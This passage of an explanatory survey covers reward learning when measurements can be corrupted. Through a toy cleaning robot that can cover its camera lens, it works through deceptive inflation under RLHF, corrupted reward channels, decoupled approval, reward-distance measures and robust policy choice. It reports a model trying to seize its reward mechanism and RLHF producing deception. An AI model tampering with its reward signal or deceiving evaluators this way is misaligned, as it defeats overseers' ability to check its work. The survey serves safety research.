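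The paper also makes the environment easy, with no traps, an action for staying in any state, and many states with high true reward, but an agent that tries to maximise true reward can still do as badly as one that maximises observed reward. Suppose there are ten risky states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the agent settles on the one it considers best. But the same observations could come from a world where that state has a true reward of 0.1 and the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. Only two states are corrupt in that world, yet the agent gets 0.9 less than it could on every step. The result holds for almost any initial beliefs about the corruption.

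A robot that treats the camera as evidence therefore still needs other evidence. If it has none, its beliefs about covered lenses come entirely from its initial assumptions.

### Evaluators who see only the images

The measurement can also be a person's judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare recordings of a system's behaviour, a program fits a reward to their choices, and the system learns to maximise that reward. As shown earlier, comparisons can separate the outcome reward from the measurement reward if the judge sees the room. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a judge who doesn't see everything.

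In this model, the evaluator cares about a recording's true return (its total reward) but sees only observations. The evaluator uses these to form a belief about what happened, and prefers the recording with the higher expected return under that belief, with Boltzmann-rational mistakes. Standard RLHF ignores the role of this belief and treats the choices as judgements about what really happened.

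In the dirty room example, suppose each recording covers a single step from D and the evaluator sees only the camera image. When the image shows a clean room, the evaluator assigns probability 0.9 to the room being clean and 0.1 to something covering the lens.

| The step ends in | True outcome | Image | Return the evaluator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | dirty | 0 |
| C | 1 | clean | 0.9 |
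| T | 0 | clean | 0.9 |

Standard RLHF learns the reward in the last column, which is 0.9 times the measurement reward. The robot is therefore rewarded for clean images, even though the evaluator wants clean rooms and slightly distrusts the camera.

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which such a reward can go wrong, both relative to a policy that is optimal for the true reward. In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the policy's results by more on average, and the policy looks better as a result, as when a robot covers the lens. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the results by less, but the true return is lower. Suppose the robot could send a photograph of the uncovered lens after cleaning, which would lower the true return by 0.05. The evaluator would then credit it with 0.95 instead of 0.9, so the robot would send the photograph, although cleaning without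 it has a true return of 1.

They prove that when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that is optimal for the learned reward but not for the true one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This holds as long as the truly optimal policy is not also optimal for the learned reward.

The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew the robot's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about the environment. An evaluator who knew that the robot always covers the lens would give it no credit for a clean image. In the calculation above, the 0.9 stays the same however the robot behaves, so training rewards the robot for covering the lens.

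### What a model of the evaluator's beliefs recovers

A designer who knows the evaluator's beliefs can correct for them, at least in part. Lang and colleagues determine exactly what unlimited comparisons then leave open. Write G for the true return function, and B for the matrix that turns returns into the evaluator's expected returns. Another return function fits the same choices if and only if it equals

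G + G' + c,

where c is a constant and G' meets two conditions. The evaluator's expectation of G' must be zero for every sequence of observations, and some reward function on states must produce G' as its return. In their notation, G' lies in ker B ∩ im Γ, which they call the ambiguity.

Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change the best policy even in the training environment, because information about what the evaluator wants is missing.

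For the one-step recordings, G' can be any multiple of (0, 0.1, −0.9) on D, C and T, since 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Subtracting this vector once from the outcome returns (0, 1, 0) gives (0, 0.9, 0.9), the reward that standard RLHF learned. Subtracting it twice gives (0, 0.8, 1.8), under which a covered lens is worth more than twice as much as a clean room. So even though the designer now knows exactly how suspicious the evaluator is, the outcome reward, the scaled measurement reward and a reward worse than either all still fit. Lang and colleagues also give an example in which some of the return functions that fit lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

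Longer recordings can remove the ambiguity if the evaluator's trust varies. Suppose the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that the room is clean if the image turns clean at the first step, but only 60 per cent sure if it turns clean at the fourth. Setting the reward for D to 0, the designer can work out from the comparisons what each clean image is worth to the evaluator in the two cases:

0.9r_C + 0.1r_T = 0.9 and 0.6r_C + 0.4r_T = 0.6.

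The only solution is r_C = 1 and r_T = 0, which is the outcome reward. The evaluator has never seen a covered lens, but we can infer how they value one from how their suspicion lowers the value they give an image.

How well this works depends on how much the evaluator's trust varies. If the designer believes the second figure is 61 per cent instead of 60, the inferred reward for T is −0.03, a negligible error. But if the evaluator's real figures are 90 and 89 per cent and the designer assumes 90 and 88, the same one-point error gives a reward of 0.45 for a covered lens. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, but their bound on the latter errors grows as the matrix gets closer to leaving an ambiguity.

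They tested the idea on two simulated tasks in which an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only a log. In the first, the agent can hide error messages. In the second, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent asks for a long report that the evaluator would rather not read. The evaluator was also simulated, so the experiments test the method when the model of the evaluator's beliefs is exactly right.

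| Task | Evaluator's belief on seeing nothing in the log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the belief model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden errors | 50% that the agent hid an error | hides errors | hides errors |
| Hidden errors | 90% that the agent hid an error | installs, although skipping is better | skips, optimal |
| Long reports | 90% that the installation succeeded | skips the installation | installs quietly, optimal |
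| Long reports | 10% that the installation succeeded | installs with a long report | installs quietly, optimal |

The belief model led to the optimal policy in three of four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the failure in the first row to the remaining ambiguity. They call the success in the second row luck, because the theory predicts ambiguity there too.

Nobody has beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling the evaluator's expectations about the features that matter for the reward. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach, describing an evaluator by their own concepts and their beliefs about features. It works out the ambiguity that remains, studies when one belief model "covers" another, and proposes a way to achieve this in practice. In the camera example, the features would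 have to include whether something covers the lens. If the designer listed only "room clean" and "room dirty", the model could not represent the suspicion that made r_T identifiable above.

### Ratings of actions the robot did not take

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot learns the reward for state T only while it is in T, where the camera is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* calls such states self-observing. It also studies decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about a state from other states. The agent can then learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from at least one safe state, or by majority vote if it can observe it from more than 2q states and at most q are corrupt.

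In the room with the removable cover, only T is corrupt, so q = 1. If somebody in each of the three states told the robot what a covered lens is worth, the correct reports from D and C would outnumber the wrong one from T. The theorem assumes that the corruption depends on where the robot is, not on which state the report is about. A supervisor who mistakenly believes that covered lenses are harmless would give the same wrong answer from all three states, so a majority vote would select that answer.

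Watching people act doesn't necessarily provide this kind of feedback. The paper describes an agent that misreads a person's action in one of two states. The agent can't tell whether the person likes that state or is trying to leave it, so it stays there and incurs the largest possible loss. In the paper's analysis, stories and careful evaluations work better because people can describe or judge a state without anyone being in it.

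In *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an agent takes an action at each step and asks for a rating of an action, which may be a different one. The state that results from the action taken may corrupt the rating. In decoupled approval, the agent draws the action it asks about separately from the action it takes. To see why this helps, suppose the robot in the dirty room takes each of its three actions a third of the time. A supervisor rates each action in D by its chance of cleaning the room, but the channel that carries the rating to the robot reports 1 whenever the robot has just covered the lens.

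| Action | Supervisor's rating | Average rating received, asking about the action taken | Average rating received, asking about a separately drawn action |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| cover | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| wait | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

When the robot asks about the action it has just taken, covering the lens inflates the rating of covering. When it chooses which action to ask about independently of what it does, covering the lens inflates ratings regardless of which action the question is about, so cleaning still gets the highest rating. The difference in ratings between cleaning and the other actions shrinks from 0.8 to 0.53, and it disappears if the robot covers the lens every time.

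The calculation depends on two conditions. First, the corruption must not favour particular questions, although Kumar and colleagues' model allows it to. If the robot had persuaded the supervisor that covering is a good idea, asking separately wouldn't help. Second, the robot must choose the action with the best rating now rather than plan for high ratings later. A robot that adds up future ratings gains by holding the cover in place, because every later rating then arrives as 1. The supervisor's ratings must therefore already account for long-term consequences.

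REALab is a simulator for testing whether a learning algorithm has an incentive to tamper. It has no protected reward channel. One of its devices stores the reward as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the reward until the next update, and moving the other corrupts it permanently. The paper describes the design and leaves extensive experiments to later work, so it is not evidence that decoupled feedback prevents tampering in practice.

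### A trusted inspection

A designer could also send someone to look at the dusty room. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few expensive judgements from people who see everything with many cheap ones from people who don't. Suppose an inspector's report replaces the camera's reading on a randomly chosen fraction i of steps. Holding the cover in place then earns 1 − i per step instead of 1, while cleaning still earns 0.8, so covering earns less than cleaning once the inspector checks more than one step in five. If the inspector also deducts 10 for a covered lens, checking 2 per cent of steps is enough to make cleaning the better choice.

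The objection is that the inspector's report is another measurement. In the interview, one of the hosts similarly suggests putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answers that the designers would need some signal to tell the agent this, such as a button. The agent could then hypothesize that reward equals what the camera sees as long as nobody presses the button, which would also fit all the data.

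The objection is correct, but inspections are still useful. They rule out the hypothesis that only the camera's reading matters, but not the hypothesis that the reward follows the inspector's report whenever there is one. If the deployed robot can't influence the inspector's errors, the same policy is optimal whether the reward is for good reports or for clean rooms, as with the noisy camera. Bribing or deceiving an inspector may also be much harder than covering a lens. Cohen himself is interested in whether designers could make the proximal model so complex that an agent never seriously considers it.

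### Policies that pursue neither reward

So far the robot has chosen its actions by predicting rewards. Alex Turner objected in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that training need not produce such an agent. On this view, rewards select or strengthen some behaviours over others, and the trained system need not have the reward as a goal or even represent it. The hosts of Hear This Idea compare this to breeding the dog that performs a trick best. Its descendants may perform the trick well without learning that anyone was selecting for it.

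In the dirty room example, the objection matters most if covering the lens never earned the robot a 1 in training. Training then had no chance to strengthen covering, and a robot whose policy is a set of habits may keep cleaning in the second building. Knowing which rewards fit its training data wouldn't be enough to predict this. The objection is weaker if the robot sometimes covered the lens in training and received a 1, because training then strengthened covering in the same way as cleaning.

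Cohen replies that an agent that must learn its goal in a new situation has to treat some observation as information about that goal, and it can interfere with that observation. He also thinks it would take very strong evidence to show that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to. He accepts that a system trained for a narrow task might pursue only that task, in which case his assumption 3 would fail. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, asks which reinforcement learning algorithms optimise the reward and under what conditions, and disputes Turner's thesis even for simple methods that adjust a policy directly without a model of the world.

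There is some evidence that trained systems sometimes act on the process that scores them. Bengio and colleagues report that a leading AI developer saw one model try and fail to gain control of its reward mechanism. Lang and colleagues cite 2024 work in which RLHF led to deceptive behaviour when evaluators had only part of the information or too little time. These observations don't show whether such a system would pursue the score by new means after training.

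*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes how an agent trained on a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, collecting points while losing every race. It may have been pursuing points, or it may simply have learned to circle there. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the game so that circling no longer scores and some unfamiliar action does, and let the agent see the score without training it further. An agent pursuing points should switch to the new action, one that only learned to circle should keep circling, and one trying to win should start racing.

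## Measuring and limiting the loss that remains

Sometimes nobody can run the test that would distinguish the outcome reward from the measurement reward. The designer must still decide whether to deploy a robot that optimises one of them, and so needs to know how much the two rewards differ and how large the loss could be if the robot optimises the wrong one.

The numerical difference between two rewards is a poor measure of how differently they rank policies. If R is any reward that prefers some policies to others, 0.001 × R and −0.001 × R are almost equal everywhere but rank all policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to motivate a better measure. It also rejects accuracy on a test set, because that covers only situations like those in the test data, and an agent that optimises the reward moves to others.

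### Computing a STARC distance

STARC stands for "standardised reward comparison". It is a family of distances, all of which follow the same three steps for a given environment.

1. Remove potential shaping and next-state redistribution. One way is to fix a reference policy, compute its value function V under the reward R, and replace R(s, a, s') with the average over s' of [R(s, a, s') + γV(s')] − V(s). This is the action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), over the reference policy.
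2. Normalise. Divide the resulting list of numbers by its length (the square root of the sum of squares, for example), so that positive scaling has no effect. A list of zeros stays as it is.
3. Measure the distance between the two lists. The straight-line distance between lists of length 1 is at most 2, so we halve it here to get a scale from 0 to 1.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that the distance between two rewards is 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. This distance is a pseudometric, meaning that it can be 0 for two different functions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes this property as ideal for finding equivalent rewards.

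For the dirty room, the reference policy is "always wait", which earns nothing in D under either reward. The table shows what each action in D gains over waiting. In C and T every action has the same effect, so all entries there are 0.

| Action in D | Training room, outcome reward | Training room, measurement reward | Second building, outcome reward | Second building, measurement reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
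| clean | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| cover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the training room, the two lists are identical, so the distance is 0. In the second building, their lengths are 8 and about 12.8. Dividing each list by its length gives (1, 0, 0) and (0.62, 0.78, 0), and half the distance between them is 0.43. If the brushes wear out instead, both 8s fall to 3 and the distance stays at 0.

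The rewards are the same in all three cases, so the result depends on the dynamics used in step 1. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues advise using the dynamics of the environment in which the reward will be evaluated. A designer who uses the training dynamics instead will get a distance of 0, even though the two rewards differ on covering the camera.

### From distance to loss

Write J₁(π) for the value of policy π under reward R₁, and "range" for the gap between the best and worst values under R₁. Suppose R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Then, for every STARC distance d,

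J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × range × d(R₁, R₂).

The worst-case loss also has a lower bound. For any two rewards, some such pair of policies loses at least L × range × d(R₁, R₂). The positive constants U and L depend on the environment and the version of the distance, but not on the rewards. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any two distances that satisfy both bounds differ by at most constant factors.

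These bounds cover every pair of policies, so the distance can be large even when both rewards have the same best policy. If an attempt to cover the lens succeeds with probability 0.79, an optimal robot cleans under either reward, yet the distance is 0.38 because the rewards compare some suboptimal policies differently. A robot that cleans on 98.75 per cent of its steps in D and waits on the rest earns 9.74 under both rewards. A robot that only tries to cover the lens also earns 9.74 in readings, but 0 in clean rooms. A training process that stops slightly short of the optimum could end with either robot.

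The constant U also matters, because the loss can be total even when the distance is small. In the building with the noisy camera, "cover" smears the lens for one step, and a dirty room then reads as clean with probability 0.9. Compared with waiting, cleaning gains 5.6 in readings and smearing gains 0.7, while under the outcome reward they gain 8 and 0. The halved distance between the two rewards is only 0.06. But the robot can collect the 0.7 again on every step, so the best policy for readings keeps smearing the lens and never cleans. With "always clean" as the reference policy, the distance between the same two rewards is 0.39. A rule such as "accept anything below 0.1" therefore can't be interpreted without calculating U for that environment and that version of the distance.

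In practice, STARC distances predict loss fairly well. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, two earlier measures. But distances estimated from samples can be much too high, because sampling noise always adds to the estimate. In a simulated robot-arm task, the four rewards they tested came out in the expected order, but the estimates were too high. They estimated a distance of about 0.90, on the unhalved scale, between a reward and a shaped copy of it, when the true distance is 0.

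### What EPIC and DARD treat as equivalent

EPIC, the older of these two measures, doesn't use the dynamics at all. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove potential shaping by replacing R(s, a, s') with

R(s, a, s') + average of [γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where the designer draws the action A and the states S and S' independently from chosen distributions. They then compute the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over a set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

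In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) propose DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance), which draws the random states from a model of the environment. They do this because EPIC evaluates learned rewards on impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, where those rewards are unreliable.

Both formulas simplify because our two rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches. EPIC subtracts the overall average reward, and DARD subtracts the average reward for a random action from the current state. The table gives the resulting distances, computed with equal weight on all states for EPIC and with random actions for DARD.

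| Case | Do the rewards rank all policies alike? | STARC, halved | EPIC | DARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact camera, training room | yes | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Exact camera, second building | no | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noisy camera the robot cannot influence | yes | 0 | 0.71 | at least 0.43 |

EPIC gives the same distance in both buildings because it tests whether the rewards agree under all dynamics. With the noisy camera, that distance is the same as for two uncorrelated rewards. Apart from scaling and a constant, the rewards differ only by next-state redistribution, which neither EPIC nor DARD removes. The result is a reasonable warning for a designer who knows nothing about the deployment, but a false alarm for one who knows that the robot can't affect the camera.

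The EPIC distance also depends on which transitions the designer samples. T never appears in the training footage, so if the designer takes the transitions from there, the two rewards have the same values throughout and the distance falls to 0. If a fraction t of the recorded arrivals are in T, and the rest are split equally between D and C, the distance is √(t/(1 + t)). If one arrival in 10,000 is in T, the distance is about 0.01.

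A reward model that had learned the measurement reward would have a mean squared error of only 0.0001 on such data, but the loss in the second building would still be 9.76, however small t became. Like the average difference discussed earlier, training error reflects only the situations in the data, not those that optimisation leads to.

Gleave and colleagues account for this in their bound on the loss between optimal policies, which holds in unseen environments too:

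loss ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × (EPIC distance)/(1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward. K is a number large enough that K times the frequency of each transition in the coverage data is at least its probability, at any time, under either optimal policy. A robot that covers the lens on its first step makes K at least 10,000 here, so the bound is enormous despite the small distance.

DARD's use of the dynamics helps when they stay the same. In a robot-arm task, Wulfe and colleagues trained one reward by regression on labelled rewards and another from preferences. Policies trained on the regression reward scored 82.3, while those trained on the preference-based reward scored 32.8. With data from random actions, EPIC put the preference-based reward closer to the true reward (0.165 against 0.182), while DARD put it further away (0.064 against 0.050). But Wulfe and colleagues assume that the dynamics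 will be similar in deployment, and that assumption fails when the camera comes within the agent's reach. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues add that DARD has no proven bound on loss and that rewards for impossible transitions can still affect the distance it gives.

### Learned rewards in an altered maze

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on the maze task from Fu and colleagues' AIRL experiments. They learned rewards in the training maze and measured the distance between each learned reward and the true reward there. They then used each learned reward to train new policies, both in that maze and in one with the wall moved. The table below gives these policies' returns under the true reward, averaged over nine runs. Returns closer to zero are better.

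| Reward used for training | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, expert coverage | EPIC, mixed coverage | Return, training maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on labelled rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, reward on states | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
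| AIRL, reward on states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | under 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance in the training maze predicted good returns in both mazes. AIRL with a state-only reward did poorly, although it transferred near-optimally in Fu and colleagues' experiment. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the training maze, with returns of about −5, so the rewards seem to have been adequate only on the paths those policies took.

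"Mirage" is the closest case to a covered camera. Gleave and colleagues built it by hand to equal the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random movement rarely reaches that spot and an expert has no reason to go there, so Mirage looks nearly perfect on both kinds of data. A mixture of the two exposes the difference because it gets around the wall, then strays and happens to reach the spot. If the spot had been out of reach during testing, like the lens in the training room, no coverage data from that maze would have revealed the difference.

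### Choosing a policy while both rewards still fit

Most algorithms pick one of the rewards that fit the data and optimise it as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set. For each possible decision, the designer computes the largest loss under any reward in the set. The robust choice is the decision whose largest loss is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest value the "uninformativeness" of the data for the decision. A later version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026.

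Suppose the outcome reward and the measurement reward are the only candidates in the second building.

| Policy | Value, outcome reward | Value, measurement reward | Loss, outcome reward | Loss, measurement reward | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always clean | 9.76 | 9.76 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| cover the lens | 0 | 10 | 9.76 | 0 | 9.76 |
| always wait | 0 | 0 | 9.76 | 10 | 10 |

Cleaning is by far the most robust choice because it is nearly optimal under both rewards, so the designer doesn't need to know which one is right.

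If the robot may randomise, however, minimising the largest loss means sometimes covering the lens. Covering it with a probability of about 2.4 per cent, and cleaning otherwise, lowers the largest loss from 0.244 to 0.238. This gives up a little outcome value to hedge against the measurement reward being right. A designer who wants to avoid this can maximise the lowest value instead. The robot then always cleans, which gives 9.76 under either reward.

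Suppose the building's manager uses the same pair of rewards to ask how much better cleaning is than covering. The answer is 9.76 under the outcome reward and −0.24 under the measurement reward. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm for such questions, Rob-ReL, finds the largest and smallest differences in value between two policies over all rewards that fit. It returns their midpoint as the estimate and half the gap between them as the possible error. Here the estimate is 4.76, give or take 5, so the manager can't tell which policy is better.

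In the paper's simulation, six pieces of feedback from a person called Alice showed only that the strength of her preference for one driving policy over another lay between −0.62 and 1.02. Rob-ReL estimated it at 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82, and the true value was 0.39. Using an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have doubled the worst-case error to about 1.64. Rob-ReL doesn't choose policies, so the table above applies the general principle rather than the algorithm.

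The guarantee requires the true reward to be in the set. Suppose a designer considers only two rewards, each based on a different camera, and the robot can cover both lenses with one cloth. Covering them is optimal under both rewards, so the largest calculated loss is 0 even though the room stays dirty. The designer cannot tell from this result that the outcome reward is missing from the set.

Adding every conceivable reward to the set causes the opposite problem. Footage of an optimal robot in the training room shows only that r_C ≥ r_D. If each reward may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the set includes one function that gives reward only for arriving in T and another that rewards every arrival except in T. Always cleaning loses 10 under the first, and covering the lens loses 10 under the second. The robust policy is to choose between cleaning and covering by a coin toss, which limits the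 loss to 5. Lazzati and Metelli accept that the data sometimes can't support a robust decision, and that the designer must then collect more feedback or settle for a weaker guarantee.

In this example, one comparison would be enough. A judge watches two recordings, one in which the robot covers the lens and one in which the room stays dirty in plain view, and can see the room in both. If the judge doesn't rate the covered lens higher, then r_T ≤ r_D. Cleaning is then optimal under every remaining reward, so the largest loss drops from 5 to 0, even though r_T could still be anything from 0 to r_D.

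A designer willing to assign probabilities could average over the two original candidates instead. The robot should then clean unless the measurement reward has a probability above 97.6 per cent, the same threshold as in the robot's own decision about testing the camera. The training data can't change that probability, so the result depends on where it comes from.

### Rewards inferred from language models

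Researchers have begun to infer rewards from language models trained with human feedback or a substitute for it. *IR³* (2026) mixes one response from the trained model with several from the model before training, and fits a reward that identifies the trained model's response. It assumes that training multiplied the probability of each response by exp(R/β), up to a constant for each prompt. Under that assumption, the data determine the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. They provide little information about responses that neither model ever gives, and *IR³* acknowledges that several rewards can produce the same policy.

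*Learning from Failures* (2025) argues that earlier reconstructions leave more ambiguity than necessary because they treat all pairs of responses alike. It gives special attention to failures and reports sharper and more stable rewards. This resembles the earlier advice to select cleaning attempts that the camera misread. However, it helps distinguish outcomes from measurements only if the failures include cases where the two disagree. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* shows that the set of rewards consistent with the data shrinks as data from additional imperfect demonstrators are added, and tests its approach on language-model fine-tuning and a grid world.

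In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) make the most direct attempt to measure the remaining ambiguity. They audit a model trained with reinforcement learning to write less toxic text. Each candidate reward is a weighted sum of features that a fixed encoder computes from the text. They start with a broad probability distribution over the weights and update it on pairs of completions, one from the trained model and one from the original. They measure ambiguity by the volume of the resulting distribution and report that this volume shrinks over successive rounds of data.

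The distribution over reward weights can shrink in volume while some ambiguity remains unchanged. If one feature tracks an outcome, another tracks its measurement, and the two always agree in the data, the data determine only the sum of their weights. The distribution narrows along the sum, which reduces its total volume, but stays as wide as before along the difference.

The approximation that Bou and colleagues use can hide such a tie because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose two weights each start with a variance of 1, and the evidence is approximated as Gaussian. When the method gives each weight a variance of 0.01, it implies a variance of 0.02 for their difference, but the correct variance is still 2. An auditor who suspects that two features are tied should examine the difference between their weights directly, using a method that allows the weights to be correlated.

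As a further check, Bou and colleagues retrained the original model on the inferred reward and reported reductions in toxicity comparable to those from the true reward. This is good evidence that the inferred reward can replace the true one for that kind of training. But the "true" reward here is a toxicity classifier's score, which is itself a measurement. If the classifier misses some kinds of abuse, an inferred reward that matches its scores perfectly will miss them too.
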